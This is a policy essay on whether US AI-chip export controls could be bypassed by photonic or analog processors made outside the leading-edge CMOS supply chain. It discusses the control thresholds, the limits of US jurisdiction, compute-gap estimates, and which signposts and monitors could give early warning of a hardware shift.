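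A faster successor would remove most of these doubts. At five times the lower rating, it would have a TPP of 5,240, which would put it on the list whatever its area, and 2,291 such chips would exceed the data-centre limit. So the rules work fairly well for a photonic chip that competes with GPUs one for one, provided it counts as digital. They work less well for a system that competes by combining many processors that are each below the threshold.

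### Why the manufacturing rules depend on silicon

The foundry presumption exists because a foundry cannot easily check a chip's performance. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) found that customers could misrepresent what a chip does, that contracts could forbid a foundry from studying the design file, and that even the file might not show the chip's performance. The Bureau wanted measures that could be verified, and a foundry knows which node it is using and can establish the transistor count with the company that packages the chip.

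The presumption applies to logic chips made at 16/14 nm or below, or with non-planar transistors. Under the 2025 version, a qualifying foundry or an approved packaging company could rebut it by confirming that the finished product had fewer than 30 billion transistors. In November 2026 the Bureau ended that option for designers in China and some other countries. Those designers now generally need approved or authorized status, according to National Law Review.

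These measures cover Lightmatter's processor, but only because of its electronics. Its 12 nm control logic brings it under the presumption, and its 50 billion transistors are too many for the transistor-count exception. IBM's 14 nm analog in-memory chip also meets the node test. PACE's 28 nm control chip and ACCEL's 180 nm electronic half do not.

A photonic die has no meaningful transistor count. The Bureau worried that a customer could order an ordinary die just below the transistor limit and pay another company to package it into a more powerful product. Photonic processors raise a similar risk because their makers routinely combine separate optical and electronic dies. A foundry that makes only the optical die has no finished processor to rate, and the presumption would not prompt it to investigate.

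Another set of rules generally requires suppliers to get a licence before sending even ordinary American equipment to Chinese fabs that make "advanced-node" chips. For logic chips, the definition uses the same boundary of 16/14 nm or non-planar transistors. A fab that makes photonic dies and 28 nm electronics falls outside the logic definition, however good its processors are.

The definition also covers advanced memory chips, whatever type of processor they are used with. A photonic system that needs fast DRAM still depends on a memory factory, and Chinese memory factories that meet the definition face the restrictions. The separate export control on high-bandwidth memory also applies regardless of what the memory is for. Memory controls may therefore still constrain AI systems whose processors are no longer covered.

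The control list describes chipmaking machines by what they do to a wafer. Most of the recent entries cover steps in making advanced silicon, so they do little to restrict a process that doesn't need those steps. The exceptions include machines that grow very uniform layers of materials other than silicon, the first item in Westcon-Comstor's *Annex A*, a distributor's copy of entry 3B001. Manufacturers use such layers to make lasers because silicon emits light poorly, so a photonics company that wanted to make its own light sources might need a controlled machine.

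Even so, US control over foreign versions of these machines is narrow. In December 2024 the Bureau introduced two rules restricting chipmaking tools made abroad. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* lists the entries each one covers. The rule for sales to China in general leaves out the machines at the top of 3B001. The other rule includes them, but only for sales involving companies with a Footnote 5 designation on the Entity List. Those companies run fabs that the Bureau believes are making advanced-node chips or soon will be. It first gave the designation to 16 entities, according to Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology*. These two rules would not stop a photonics fab without the designation from buying the foreign machine, though the supplier's own government might object.

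The Entity List is the rule least dependent on technology, because it restricts companies by name. The Bureau could add a photonics company at any time. But a listing only limits what the company can get from suppliers subject to American law.

### When American law reaches a foreign chip

The United States claims authority over products that are on its territory or originate there and, through the foreign direct product rules, over some products made entirely abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security explains that these rules apply to particular combinations of product, destination, user and use. In general, they cover a foreign chip if it is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if it comes from a factory in which a major piece of equipment is such a product. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule kept the worldwide version of the foreign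 direct product rule for advanced computing chips.

Suppose a Chinese company makes a photonic processor with a TPP of 6,000, and its digital parts satisfy the entry. The processor now fits the description in 3A090. There are three cases:

- The company designs it with American software or makes it on an old line with American machines. The foreign direct product rule may well cover it, even if the machines were legal to sell and have been there for twenty years.
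- The company uses Chinese software and machines, but the finished server contains a listed American chip. The server can remain under US control because of that chip. The data-centre rule allows no exemption for a small American share.
- The company uses no American technology, machines or parts. The processor still fits the description, but the United States has no jurisdiction over it.

The Bureau has assumed that the last case would be rare. It wrote in its 2025 rule that exceeding the original chip thresholds is "extremely challenging" without American technology, software and tools. This is well founded for leading-edge CMOS, but a hardware shift would undermine it because manufacturers would need older machines that more suppliers could make.

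Jurisdiction also matters less when a sale takes place inside China, because American officials cannot stop a shipment from a fab in Shanghai to a data centre in Guizhou. They can deny the seller new machines, spare parts and software, but this hurts a company making 5 nm chips far more than one that can buy everything it needs in China.

US controls have more influence over foreign buyers. A Malaysian data centre that bought Chinese processors covered by the foreign direct product rule could lose access to American chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip licensing. But buying a processor that falls outside US jurisdiction would not count as evasion, so Washington would need another legal or diplomatic way to discourage it.

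The gaps in the descriptions are therefore easier to fix. The Bureau could remove the word "digital", define bit length for analog inputs, and set a separate limit for processors with no counted area. But these changes would not give it authority over a factory that needs nothing from American suppliers.

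## Whether an unlikely shift is worth hedging against

The gaps in the rules for photonic and analog processors matter only if somebody builds a processor worth controlling, and so far nobody has. The case for preparing anyway has four premises:

1. The chance of a hardware shift is low but not negligible.
2. A shift would badly damage what the controls protect.
3. Some ways of preparing cost little.
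4. Those preparations would reduce the damage.

If all four conditions hold, a government should pay for the cheap preparations even though it will probably never need them. There is decent evidence about how much damage a shift would do, poor evidence about how likely one is, and hardly any about whether preparing would help.

### How likely a shift is

Nobody appears to have published a rigorous estimate of how likely this shift is. The closest thing is a question on Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast events, titled *Will photonic tensor cores be ubiquitous in machine learning by 2030?* (A tensor core is the part of a chip that multiplies matrices.) In December 2024 the combined forecast of 96 people was 13%, with a range of 5% to 21%. By November 2025 it had fallen to 7%.

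The forecasts show only that a small group of volunteers thought photonics was unlikely to succeed quickly, and thought it less likely a year later. Neither number is the probability of a hardware shift. The controls would still work if photonic cores became ubiquitous in packages that only TSMC can make. But a shift would take only a few large Chinese data centres, and they might use analog memory cells instead of light.

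Experts disagree, though perhaps less than it seems. In *The bottlenecks, architectures and future pathways of optoelectronic integration*, Wu and Chen (2026) interview Qionghai Dai of Tsinghua University, who worked on the ACCEL vision chip. Dai expects optical processors in specialised devices, such as wearable sensors and inspection cameras, within five to ten years. He thinks general-purpose optical computing is much further away, and his caution is persuasive because he is an enthusiast for the technology. In his view, the deepest obstacles are physical. Optical nonlinearity is hard to achieve, and nobody has a working optical memory at a useful scale. Optical components are also 100 to 1,000 times larger than transistors, and he does not expect a single breakthrough to close that gap.

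Yichen Shen, the founder of Lightelligence, is far more optimistic. In Shanghai Municipal Government's *'Shanghai takes the lead'* (2026), he predicts that silicon photonic chips will grow from under 3% of the chips in computing centres to over 30% within five years. Shen sells such chips, and his company had one of Hong Kong's biggest stock-market listings of the year, according to The Next Web's *China opens its first photonic computing lab* (2026). His example of the technology in use is a cluster of 10,000 GPUs, which suggests he is counting optical links as well as processors. If so, his forecast could come true without a shift away from CMOS hardware. Dai also considers optical links in very large clusters "essentially unavoidable".

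The history of chipmaking gives some reason to expect CMOS to stay dominant. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a CSIS paper on how China might respond to the controls, describes how IBM and Bell Labs invested heavily in X-ray lithography in the 1980s, when optical lithography seemed close to its limits. But optical lithography kept improving, and in 2022 SMIC surprised experts by reaching 7 nm with DUV machines. In both cases, people had underestimated the established technology. The paper also mentions Chinese companies that skipped a generation of technology, such as BYD, which leads in electric cars without having mastered the combustion engine. But electric cars already worked when BYD started making them, while no photonic processor yet works at the scale of an AI data centre.

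On this evidence, estimates of the chance of a shift away from CMOS in the next ten years could reasonably range from well under 1% to perhaps 10%. This range is a judgement, and calculations from the published figures would not narrow it much.

### What the controls protect

*Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group on 2 December 2026, estimates how different American policies would affect the computing gap. Rhodium defines the gap as the computing installed in the United States divided by all the computing available to Chinese firms. Under a "transactional" policy, Washington lets Chinese firms rent American chips through the big American cloud companies. Under robust enforcement, Washington polices remote access and smuggling and withdraws licences to export H200 chips to China.

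| | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production stays weak | 2030, if it grows strongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Transactional policy** | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| **Robust enforcement** | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Rhodium thinks a muddle between the two policies is the likeliest outcome.

Suppose the United States has 100 units of computing in 2030. If Chinese chip production stays weak, Chinese firms have 20 units under the transactional policy and about 6 under robust enforcement. If production grows strongly, they have 33 and 20. Enforcement therefore keeps about 14 units from them in either case. (This assumes that the American total is the same under both policies, which it may not be.)

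Rhodium did not model a hardware shift, but its figures allow a rough comparison. Under robust enforcement, strong growth in conventional chip production gives Chinese firms about 14 extra units of computing, which cuts the gap from 17 times to 5. Photonic processors that supplied as much computing would have the same effect. But if Huawei and SMIC had already achieved that growth, another 14 units would only cut the gap from 5 times to about 3. A shift would therefore do the most damage if conventional Chinese chipmaking stayed weak, and Chinese planners would also have the most reason to try alternative hardware in that case.

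A computing gap doesn't measure the gap in what AI models can do. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the American computing advantage at roughly 16 times, well above Rhodium's estimate, yet finds that the best Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that the November 2026 data-centre rule is worth about six months of AI lead if the Commerce Department enforces it.

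People disagree about how much six months matters. Rhodium describes a split over recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Anthropic and many advocates of tight controls think the United States has a limited time to use its computing lead before AI systems can build their successors unaided. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and others see recursive self-improvement as another step in the ordinary development of the technology.

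If the next few years are decisive, a photonic computer that arrives in the late 2030s will be too late to matter. If progress is gradual, a late shift could still do harm, but each month of lead is worth less. So the people who value the controls most, because they expect the next few years to be decisive, have the least reason to hedge against a late shift. An early shift would be much worse for them, but it is unlikely on Dai's timetable.

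### Whether cheap preparations would help

The cheapest preparations are to have a few specialists follow the technology and to draft new definitions for the chip rules before anyone exploits the gaps. Nobody seems to have published a cost estimate for either. Rules for a product that hardly anyone sells should create little paperwork. For comparison, ChinaTalk reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security expects about a hundred extra licence applications a year from the November rule, which covers a busy trade. Restricting the equipment used in older fabs would be far more expensive, because many ordinary manufacturers buy it.

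The Bureau is short of people, so assigning even a small team to alternative hardware such as photonics may leave fewer analysts to trace smuggled GPUs. Ball (2025) says in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that Congress has not given the Bureau enough money to run the chip controls properly, and that the Bureau's computer systems are out of date.

The harder problem is that better definitions would not extend American jurisdiction to a Chinese factory that needs nothing from American suppliers, which is the main case the hedge is meant to cover.

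Monitoring could give governments time to respond. The CSIS paper suggests that China would hide an important breakthrough until it was fully developed, and that the United States might learn of it one to two years late. This is a conjecture about how a Chinese planner would think. The field is fairly open at present, and researchers publish their results and Lightelligence's founder gives interviews. Even a warning two years late could be useful, because a company with a good laboratory chip still needs factories, memory and software before it can fill a data centre.

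But a warning has value only if the government can act on it. If the only response is another export ban, the warning will often be useless. A government could use the extra time better by preparing safety rules for large data centres whatever processors they use, or by planning for a world in which its computing lead is much smaller. So the fourth premise is true of only some preparations, and redrafting the chip rules is only a partial hedge.

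### Three objections

**Other leaks are bigger.** Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that remote access provides nearly a quarter of China's AI computing and smuggled chips another fifth. If both disappeared, China would keep about 55% of its supply, and a sixfold gap would grow to about elevenfold. Rhodium similarly estimates that robust enforcement would widen the 2027 gap from sixfold to twelvefold. ChinaTalk attributes about a fifth of China's total computing to remote access, but a third of the computing suitable for training the most advanced models.

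SMIC's DUV production is another leak, and its size is harder to predict. Chris McGuire, a former US official interviewed in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, argued in October 2025 that Chinese AI chips had probably stalled at 7 nm. If so, Rhodium's weak-production column is the better guide to 2030. Otherwise, conventional chips could close much of the gap without photonics.

The objection is correct about priorities. No photonic processor contributes anything measurable to China's AI computing today, so the next dollar of enforcement spending should go to stopping smuggling or policing remote access. But each additional smuggling investigator would eventually achieve less, and almost nobody in government may be watching photonics. The existing leaks in the controls are a reason to keep the hedge small. They also make it slightly less valuable, because a shift would do less damage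 to controls that were already failing.

**The countries that lead in CMOS might lead in the new hardware too.** CSIS made this point in 2023, noting that leading chip companies in the United States and allied countries were investing more in silicon photonics. Lightmatter, for example, is American. In Europe, a Belgian company is converting the country's last chip fab to photonics, and the Netherlands has a pilot line, according to MERICS. MERICS still expects China to play a leading role, partly because it is strong in lasers and optical fibre.

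Suppose American and Chinese firms both get ten times more computing from photonic processors made in old fabs. The relative gap between them stays the same, but the US government can no longer withhold the hardware, and Chinese developers reach any given level of capability sooner, as they would with more efficient algorithms. Western leadership in the new hardware would reduce the commercial harm from a shift more than it would reduce the loss of control.

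**Reasoning from tiny probabilities can justify almost anything if the stakes are high enough.** Philosophers illustrate this with an unarmed mugger who promises an enormous reward tomorrow in exchange for your wallet. However little you believe him, he can promise a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet seem worthwhile. An official could likewise defend almost any export control by describing a terrible enough future, however unlikely.

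The best protection against this kind of mugging is to limit the possible loss and consider only scenarios supported by evidence. A hardware shift can't undo more than the controls would otherwise have achieved, and Rhodium's figures give a rough idea of how much computing that involves. Engineers can also judge the chance of a shift from working machines that use alternative hardware and have known weaknesses, whereas the mugger offers no comparable evidence.

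The objection still applies to expensive hedges. A hedge that would prevent half the damage from a shift is worth its cost if the damage would be 1,000 times that cost and the chance of a shift is above 0.2%. If the damage would be only 20 times the cost, the chance has to be above 10%, which is the top of the plausible range. The calculation also has to include small chances that a hedge makes matters worse, as new controls might by encouraging China to look for alternatives.

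### Whether controls make a shift likelier

The controls probably encourage China to develop alternative hardware, since a Chinese company that cannot buy the best GPUs has more to gain from a substitute than one that can. CSIS warned in 2023 that the controls could "inadvertently incentivize" China to put more resources into emerging chip technologies. Ball similarly argues that further compute governance would give rivals more incentive to build their own computing ecosystem.

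Several Chinese statements support the idea. In March 2023, five months after the first big US controls, Chen Wenling, an economist at a government-backed think tank, said that photonic chips could let China "change lanes and overtake". She expected a photonic production line to be finished that year, but CSIS could not establish what happened to it. Yao Yang, an economist at Peking University, argued that the United States was hurting itself because photonic chips would eventually make electronic ones obsolete. Neither is an engineer or sets research budgets. CSIS also points to a Politburo study session in February 2023 at which an optics specialist spoke, but calls this evidence highly circumstantial.

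The October 2022 controls cannot have started China's investment in alternative chip materials and designs, which MERICS dates to the late 2010s. The national plan for 2021–2025 had also named photonics as a priority before the controls. Earlier restrictions may have contributed, since the Dutch government blocked EUV sales to China from 2019, and MERICS says Beijing wanted to get around restrictions of this kind.

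Journalists most often cite growth in research papers as evidence. *China Bets on Optical Computer Chips* (thetimes.gr, 2026) reports a count by the journal *Nature*, which found that Chinese researchers published 476 papers on optical chips in 2025, more than researchers in any other country and ten times as many as in 2017. That is growth of about 33% a year. At a steady rate, the count would have risen from about 48 in 2017 to about 200 in 2022, with most of that rise coming before the October 2022 controls. To find an effect of the controls, one would need to know whether growth accelerated afterwards, and whether it accelerated more than in other countries and fields.

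Tom's Hardware's *China doubles US research output on next-gen chips amid export bans* attributes a "research wave" to the trade war. The article relies on Emerging Technology Observatory's *The state of global chip research*, which covers papers on chip design and manufacturing from 2018 to 2023. Chinese institutions produced 34% of those papers and American institutions produced 15%. But only the last 15 months of that period followed the October 2022 controls, and research takes time to publish. China's output was also growing in every field. NBER's *China's Rise in Global Research* shows its share of world research rising from almost nothing in the 1990s to about 28% by the early 2020s. Its 34% share of chip papers is not much higher than that, though the two shares may not be strictly comparable.

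Chinese scientists also have reasons to study optical chips that are unrelated to US policy. *Prospects of photonic computing for artificial intelligence* (Zhou and Dong, 2026) cites the demand for AI computing and the physical limits of electronic processors. American and European engineers have the same motives. Jiang presented Shanghai's new photonic computing laboratory as part of an effort to get around US curbs and power constraints, but the laboratory's director, Zou Weiwen, stressed bandwidth, latency and energy efficiency.

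The evidence that controls changed Chinese behaviour is much better for conventional technology than for alternatives to CMOS. Castro (2026) argues in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* that the controls helped convince Chinese firms and policymakers to become self-sufficient, and that Huawei has benefited most. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* describes companies such as DeepSeek learning to do more with fewer or weaker chips. Both responses still rely on CMOS, and they may even draw money and engineers away from photonics because they offer a quicker return.

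Controls have therefore probably increased Chinese interest in alternative hardware, though nobody has measured by how much. Relaxing the controls now might not reduce that interest much. Hindustan Times reports that Beijing has in effect blocked imports of the H200, which Washington approved for sale, to encourage companies to use domestic chips.

If Washington's next measure restricted photonic equipment while the technology was immature, Chinese funders might conclude that American officials expected it to work, and Chinese toolmakers would gain customers who could no longer buy abroad. Following the research and drafting better definitions would be much less likely to have these effects.

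## What makes a signpost informative, and who can watch it

Following research on alternative hardware takes few resources, but the news is hard to interpret. An official who waits for a general sense that the field has changed may just react to the most prominent headline. It is better to choose signposts beforehand, meaning observations that would change the estimated chance of a hardware shift, and to decide how much each one would change it.

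### Planning around an assumption

Signposts in this sense come from assumption-based planning, a method that the American research institute RAND developed for the US Army as the Cold War ended. The method starts from what an existing plan assumes, whereas many planners extrapolate from current trends to the most likely future. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) argues that such extrapolation works badly when no single future is very likely.

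Dewar's later book, *Assumption-Based Planning*, tells planners to look for assumptions that are both "load-bearing", meaning that the plan depends on them, and vulnerable to plausible events. The chip controls depend mostly on the assumption that competitive AI computing needs leading-edge CMOS. That assumption is not very vulnerable, but even a chance of a few per cent that it will fail over ten years is enough for it to qualify.

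Besides signposts, the method produces shaping actions, which help keep an assumption true, and hedging actions, which prepare for its failure. In Dewar's example, you have an important dinner to get to and an unreliable car. Repairing the car is a shaping action, and asking to borrow a neighbour's is a hedging action. For chip controls, selling Chinese firms enough ordinary GPUs to reduce their interest in photonics would be a shaping action, and drafting a definition of analog precision would be a hedging action.

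Listing an assumption doesn't mean predicting that it will fail. In 1987 the RAND team noticed that proposed Army doctrine assumed an American lead in sophisticated long-range weapons. The Army revised the doctrine to address this, and the lead later became more secure.

There is little evidence that the method prevents surprises. Dewar and colleagues concede that nothing done in the short term can prove a planning method, and they judge theirs by whether planners find it useful. In one of their examples, the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell was considering a very expensive platform for the Troll gas field, on the assumption that gas prices would hold. Shell's planners looked for events that would come before a fall in prices, above all a political thaw that would let more Soviet gas into Europe. They identified Mikhail Gorbachev as a possible reforming leader and Abel Aganbegyan as an economist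 who might guide reform. In 1985 Gorbachev made Aganbegyan his chief economic adviser. The appointment is a good example of an early sign, but people who retell such stories tend to leave out the signposts that led nowhere.

### Three tests of a signpost

A useful signpost for a hardware shift should pass three tests:

- It is much likelier to appear if a shift is coming than if it is not.
- It appears early enough for a government to act on it.
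- It is hard to fake or misread.

Most research papers fail the first test, because scientists would publish them whether or not a shift away from CMOS was coming. Dewar and colleagues met the same problem when they imagined the United Nations replacing the United States as the world's policeman. One UN peacekeeping mission would not show that this was happening, nor would missions in three of the next four conflicts. Planners have to judge how many confirming cases would be enough, given the number of contrary ones.

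Technology is easier in this respect. Armies demonstrate a new weapon a fairly predictable time before they deploy it, so a demonstration shows roughly when deployment will follow. A photonic processor would also take time to get from a demonstration to a data centre. But some clear signs come too late. Dewar and colleagues give the example of the anti-tank weapons that caused surprise in the 1973 Arab-Israeli war. They argue that some hedging should begin at once if the first unmistakable sign may be the event itself.

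A signpost can mislead because a start-up looking for investors has a reason to exaggerate its progress, and a government that expects new export controls has a reason to conceal its own. People can also misread an honest report, for example by mistaking an optical interconnect for a processor or overlooking that a processor's electronics come from TSMC. The signpost therefore has to specify what the product does and where its parts come from.

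### How far an observation should move the estimate

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the chance that something will happen divided by the chance that it won't:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing an observation if a shift is coming, divided by the probability of seeing it if no shift is coming.

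If the starting chance of a shift is 5%, the odds are 5 to 95, or about 0.053. Suppose an independent laboratory finds that a photonic system matches a GPU cluster at running a large language model, and that such a result would appear in 50% of futures with a shift and 10% of futures without one. The likelihood ratio is 5, which raises the odds to 0.26 and the chance to about 21%. A second, independent observation that is three times as likely with a shift as without one raises the odds to 0.79 and the chance to about 44%.

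A press release is much less informative. Companies issue them whether or not their products will succeed, so the ratio might be 1.1, which would raise the chance from 5% to about 5.5%.

These ratios are judgements, because there have been too few hardware shifts to calculate them from past cases. The result also depends on the starting probability. After the same two strong observations, someone who began at 1% would be at 13%, and someone who began at 10% would be at 63%. They would still disagree, but to do the calculation, each has to state how surprising the evidence would be if no shift were coming.

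**Correlated signals.** Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the observations are independent. If three newspapers report the same laboratory test and an analyst counts each report as a separate signal with a ratio of 5, the estimate rises from 5% to 87%. It should rise only to 21%, because there was only one test.

Partial overlap is harder to notice. Suppose a state investment fund would back the processor's maker in 60% of futures with a shift and 20% of futures without one. On its own, the investment has a ratio of 3. But the fund's managers have also read the laboratory's report. After a successful test, they might invest 90% of the time if a shift is coming and 75% of the time if it is not. The ratio is then 1.2, and the investment raises the chance of a shift from 21% to 24%, rather than to 44%.

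Much of the news about photonics overlaps in this way. A striking paper leads to press coverage, a funding round and a mention in a government plan, and an observer can easily mistake these for four independent pieces of evidence.

### From laboratory result to repeat purchase

The possible signposts form a rough sequence:

| Signpost | What it would show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Laboratory result** | The physics works on a small task. | Such results are common without a shift. |
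| **Company announcement** | Somebody intends to sell a product. | The company chooses the figures. |
| **Independent test on a large model** | The complete system can compete. | The maker may be unable to produce it in quantity. |
| **Volume production in an older fab** | The maker can avoid advanced factories. | The chips may be sensors or interconnects. |
| **First large purchase** | A data-centre operator takes the product seriously. | The purchase may be a trial, or a subsidy may pay for it. |
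| **Repeat purchase** | The operator has used the product and wants more. | The shift may already be under way. |

Signposts further down the table generally give stronger evidence but leave less time to respond. An independent test together with volume production is probably the best compromise, because the two cover both conditions for a shift, performance and supply, and could come before large numbers of processors reach data centres.

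Even a repeat purchase is hard to interpret in China, where Beijing has steered companies towards domestic chips. An operator might reorder a mediocre processor because officials want it to, or because it cannot get anything better. The operator's running costs would be more informative than the order.

Nobody has to watch every signpost all the time. Dewar and colleagues allow for signposts that planners begin to monitor only after another has appeared. For example, planners could reasonably trace a company's suppliers once its system had passed an independent test, whereas tracing the suppliers of every photonics laboratory would be wasteful.

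### What the Bureau of Industry and Security can see

Dewar and colleagues advise planners to find a suitable monitor for each signpost and check that the monitoring is feasible. The Bureau of Industry and Security is an obvious candidate because it writes the chip rules. GAO, Congress's audit agency, reports in *Export Controls* (2025) that the Bureau identifies emerging technologies through advisory committees, public consultations and a steering committee with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy.

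The Emerging Technology Technical Advisory Committee has the task closest to watching for a hardware shift. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Emerging Technology Technical Advisory Committee Charter* (2026) gives it the job of helping to identify important technologies that may develop over five or ten years. It may have up to 50 members, who must hold or obtain high-level security clearances, and it should meet at least every 120 days. The government does not pay members or cover their travel expenses. The committee's estimated annual cost is $27,498, which covers about a third of one employee's time.

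In March 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Emerging Technology Technical Advisory Committee (ETTAC)* listed ten members, far fewer than its charter allows. They included computer scientists, materials scientists, and executives from Qualcomm and the toolmaker Applied Materials. None had a job title that mentioned photonics, though some may know the field well. Industry members bring knowledge that officials lack, but their employers may gain or lose from the controls they advise on.

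Other sources of technical advice have become scarcer. As of May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Technical Advisory Committees (TAC)* listed six committees, including one for electronics, computers and telecommunications. By 23 November, it listed only the emerging-technology committee and one on deregulation, with no upcoming meetings. The Bureau does not appear to have explained the change publicly.

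Engineers outside the committees also have fewer chances to warn the Bureau. It began restricting public sessions in 2025, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Limiting Public Access to Advisory Committees, Sparking Industry Concerns* (2025). But it has not ended them. A May notice in the Federal Register (2026) invited the public to an open session of the emerging-technology committee.

The Bureau's staff have little spare capacity. GAO found that the division that handles licences and writes rules had 217 posts in 2013 and 218 in 2024, while the licence applications it processed rose 53% between 2013 and 2023. The Bureau had not done bureau-wide workforce planning since 2016. It has since lost 101 employees, or 19% of its staff, according to a Bloomberg count reported in Tom's Hardware's *US export control agency has lost nearly a fifth of its licensing*.

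Licensing is likely to take priority over research when staff are short, because license applications have a statutory limit of 90 days and there is no comparable deadline for noticing a new kind of processor. In a July 2026 letter from the Senate Banking Committee (2026), its senior Democrat, Senator Elizabeth Warren, complained that the average application took 62 days in 2025, compared with 38 in 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* puts the 2024 average at 60 days, so most of the slowdown came before 2025, and points out that 62 days is well within the statutory limit.

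The annual report has only two general sentences on the Bureau's work to identify critical technologies in the 2025 fiscal year. The Bureau's new industry surveys that year concerned munitions and the chemicals used in medicines. The Bureau may gain more expertise. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) asked for $6 million and 19 posts to add specialised engineers, and Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027* reports a later request that includes 38. These requests don't show how many engineers the Bureau has hired or whether any would follow photonics.

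### What outsiders can see inside China

The Bureau can send officers to a Chinese buyer to check that American goods are where they should be. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) counted 642 such checks against about 9.35 million exports to China and Hong Kong in fiscal years 2020–2024, or one for every 14,600. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the total covers all exports, while the Bureau tries to check the risky ones. But the auditors also found that 23 of the 642 checks never took place, which managers learned only through the audit.

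More checks would help against smuggling but do little to reveal a hardware shift, because inspectors track American goods and can't use them to monitor a company that doesn't need any.

Intelligence agencies are better placed to watch for signposts, and Dewar and colleagues recommend them for those about foreign technology. Outsiders cannot judge how closely these agencies follow photonics. The agencies' findings must also reach the people who write the rules, and a warning about a new processor could be held up by weaknesses like those GAO found in how agencies share information about export licences. The Bureau kept its reports on foreign companies on a classified site that few Defense and Energy officials could use, and Energy officials did not always know a report existed.

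Other observers each see part of the picture:

- **Foundries** learn about orders long before chips reach a data centre. A Western foundry could notice a surge in demand for optical dies, but it may owe its customers confidentiality, and American officials cannot inspect a Chinese foundry's order book.
- **Customs data** can reveal unusual imports of lasers or chipmaking tools. The categories are broad, however, and sales within China never cross a border.
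- **Paper and patent trackers** cover China relatively well, but they measure research, not production. Patent offices also usually wait 18 months before publishing an application. If a productive laboratory suddenly stops publishing, its work may have become secret, or it may have failed.
- **Company accounts** are slower but harder to inflate than press releases. Lightelligence is listed in Hong Kong, so investors can look for growing sales in its audited results, although the accounts may not separate processors from interconnects.

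Monitoring is weakest for a Chinese processor that a Chinese fab makes with Chinese tools and sells to a Chinese data centre, where satellites cannot identify it. A bill before Congress would require the advisory committees to report on adversaries' advanced technologies, but the committees can analyse only the information they receive.

Poor visibility also makes a lack of news less reassuring. The independent test described earlier would appear in 50% of futures with a shift and 10% of those without one. If analysts were sure to hear about such a test, hearing of none would lower their estimate of the chance of a shift from 5% to 2.8%. If they would hear about only one such test in five, hearing of none would lower it only to 4.6%.

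## Foundry integration and hyperscaler adoption as signposts

Two kinds of commercial news come closest to showing whether the conditions for a hardware shift are met. If a foundry made photonic processors in volume on old equipment, that would be evidence that these processors can come from outside the controlled supply chain. Repeated purchases by a hyperscaler, one of the few companies that run the largest cloud data centres, would be evidence that complete photonic systems compete with GPUs. At the end of 2026, there is little evidence of either kind for photonic processors, but a great deal for optical interconnects.

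### From design kit to volume production

A foundry gives its customers a process design kit, software files that describe which components its process can make, how they behave and how closely a designer can pack them. A photonic kit covers channels that guide light, modulators that vary its brightness and detectors that turn it back into current. The release of a photonic kit shows that the foundry wants photonics customers. It is weak evidence of what they will make, because a transceiver, which converts electrical signals to light and back in a data-centre link, needs most of the same parts as a photonic processor.

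The next stage is a prototype. Foundries often put several customers' designs on one wafer to spread the cost of setting up the run. If 20 customers split a $1 million setup cost equally, each pays $50,000, which a university group can afford. Prototypes are therefore common. Companies like to announce a "tape-out", which means handing a finished design to the foundry, but this happens before anyone knows whether the chip works.

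A foundry qualifies a process by showing, over many wafers, that the components stay within agreed limits and last as long as they should. This is much harder for photonic processors than for links because a processor has many more components. Lightelligence's PACE 2 (the Tianshu card) has more than 40,000, which the company puts at about 1,000 times as many as a typical transceiver chip. If one component in 1,000 is faulty, faults occur independently, and a single fault ruins the chip, then 96% of chips with 40 components would work, but practically none with 40,000 would. For half of the larger chips to work, no more than about one component in 58,000 could be faulty. Real designs can tolerate or correct some faults, but a foundry that makes excellent transceivers may still be unable to make a large photonic processor at a reasonable cost.

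The most informative manufacturing figure is the number of wafers that enter production each month, because somebody has to pay for them. It is only useful if we also know what the wafers are for, since ten thousand wafers of optical transceivers would have no bearing on whether photonic processors can replace GPUs.

Lightelligence (formally Shanghai Xizhi Technology) has an optical switching chip for interconnects in mass production, according to its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). Its next processor, PACE 3, is still a prototype. By August the company had sent PACE 3's optical and electronic chips for manufacture and received the optical one back from the fab, but it had not yet tested the complete system.

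### Photonic manufacturing in 2026

Foundries and packaging companies outside China have invested heavily in co-packaged optics, according to Shanghai Xizhi Technology. This technology puts an optical link in the same package as the chip it serves, so the investment is in interconnects. A photonics process at TSMC, or at smaller contract manufacturers such as GlobalFoundries and Tower Semiconductor, is therefore weak evidence that photonic processors are coming.

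A large order for photonic processors at TSMC would be more interesting, but it would meet only the performance condition. It would matter as a warning mainly because a design proven at TSMC might later move to an older fab in China.

Lightelligence says it moved new projects to Chinese foundries after the United States announced tighter export controls in late 2024, and that these foundries can largely meet its present and future needs. Development of PACE 3 began in early 2025, so its optical chip probably came from a Chinese fab. Access to Chinese foundries matters more for the supply condition than any process on TSMC's list.

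It remains unclear how Lightelligence makes the electronic half of PACE 3 and where it gets the memory. If a Chinese foundry can make the electronic chip at 28 nm, the processor needs no leading-edge capacity. If the chip needs 7 nm, Lightelligence has to compete with Huawei for SMIC's limited output, and making photonic processors may leave China with fewer conventional AI chips.

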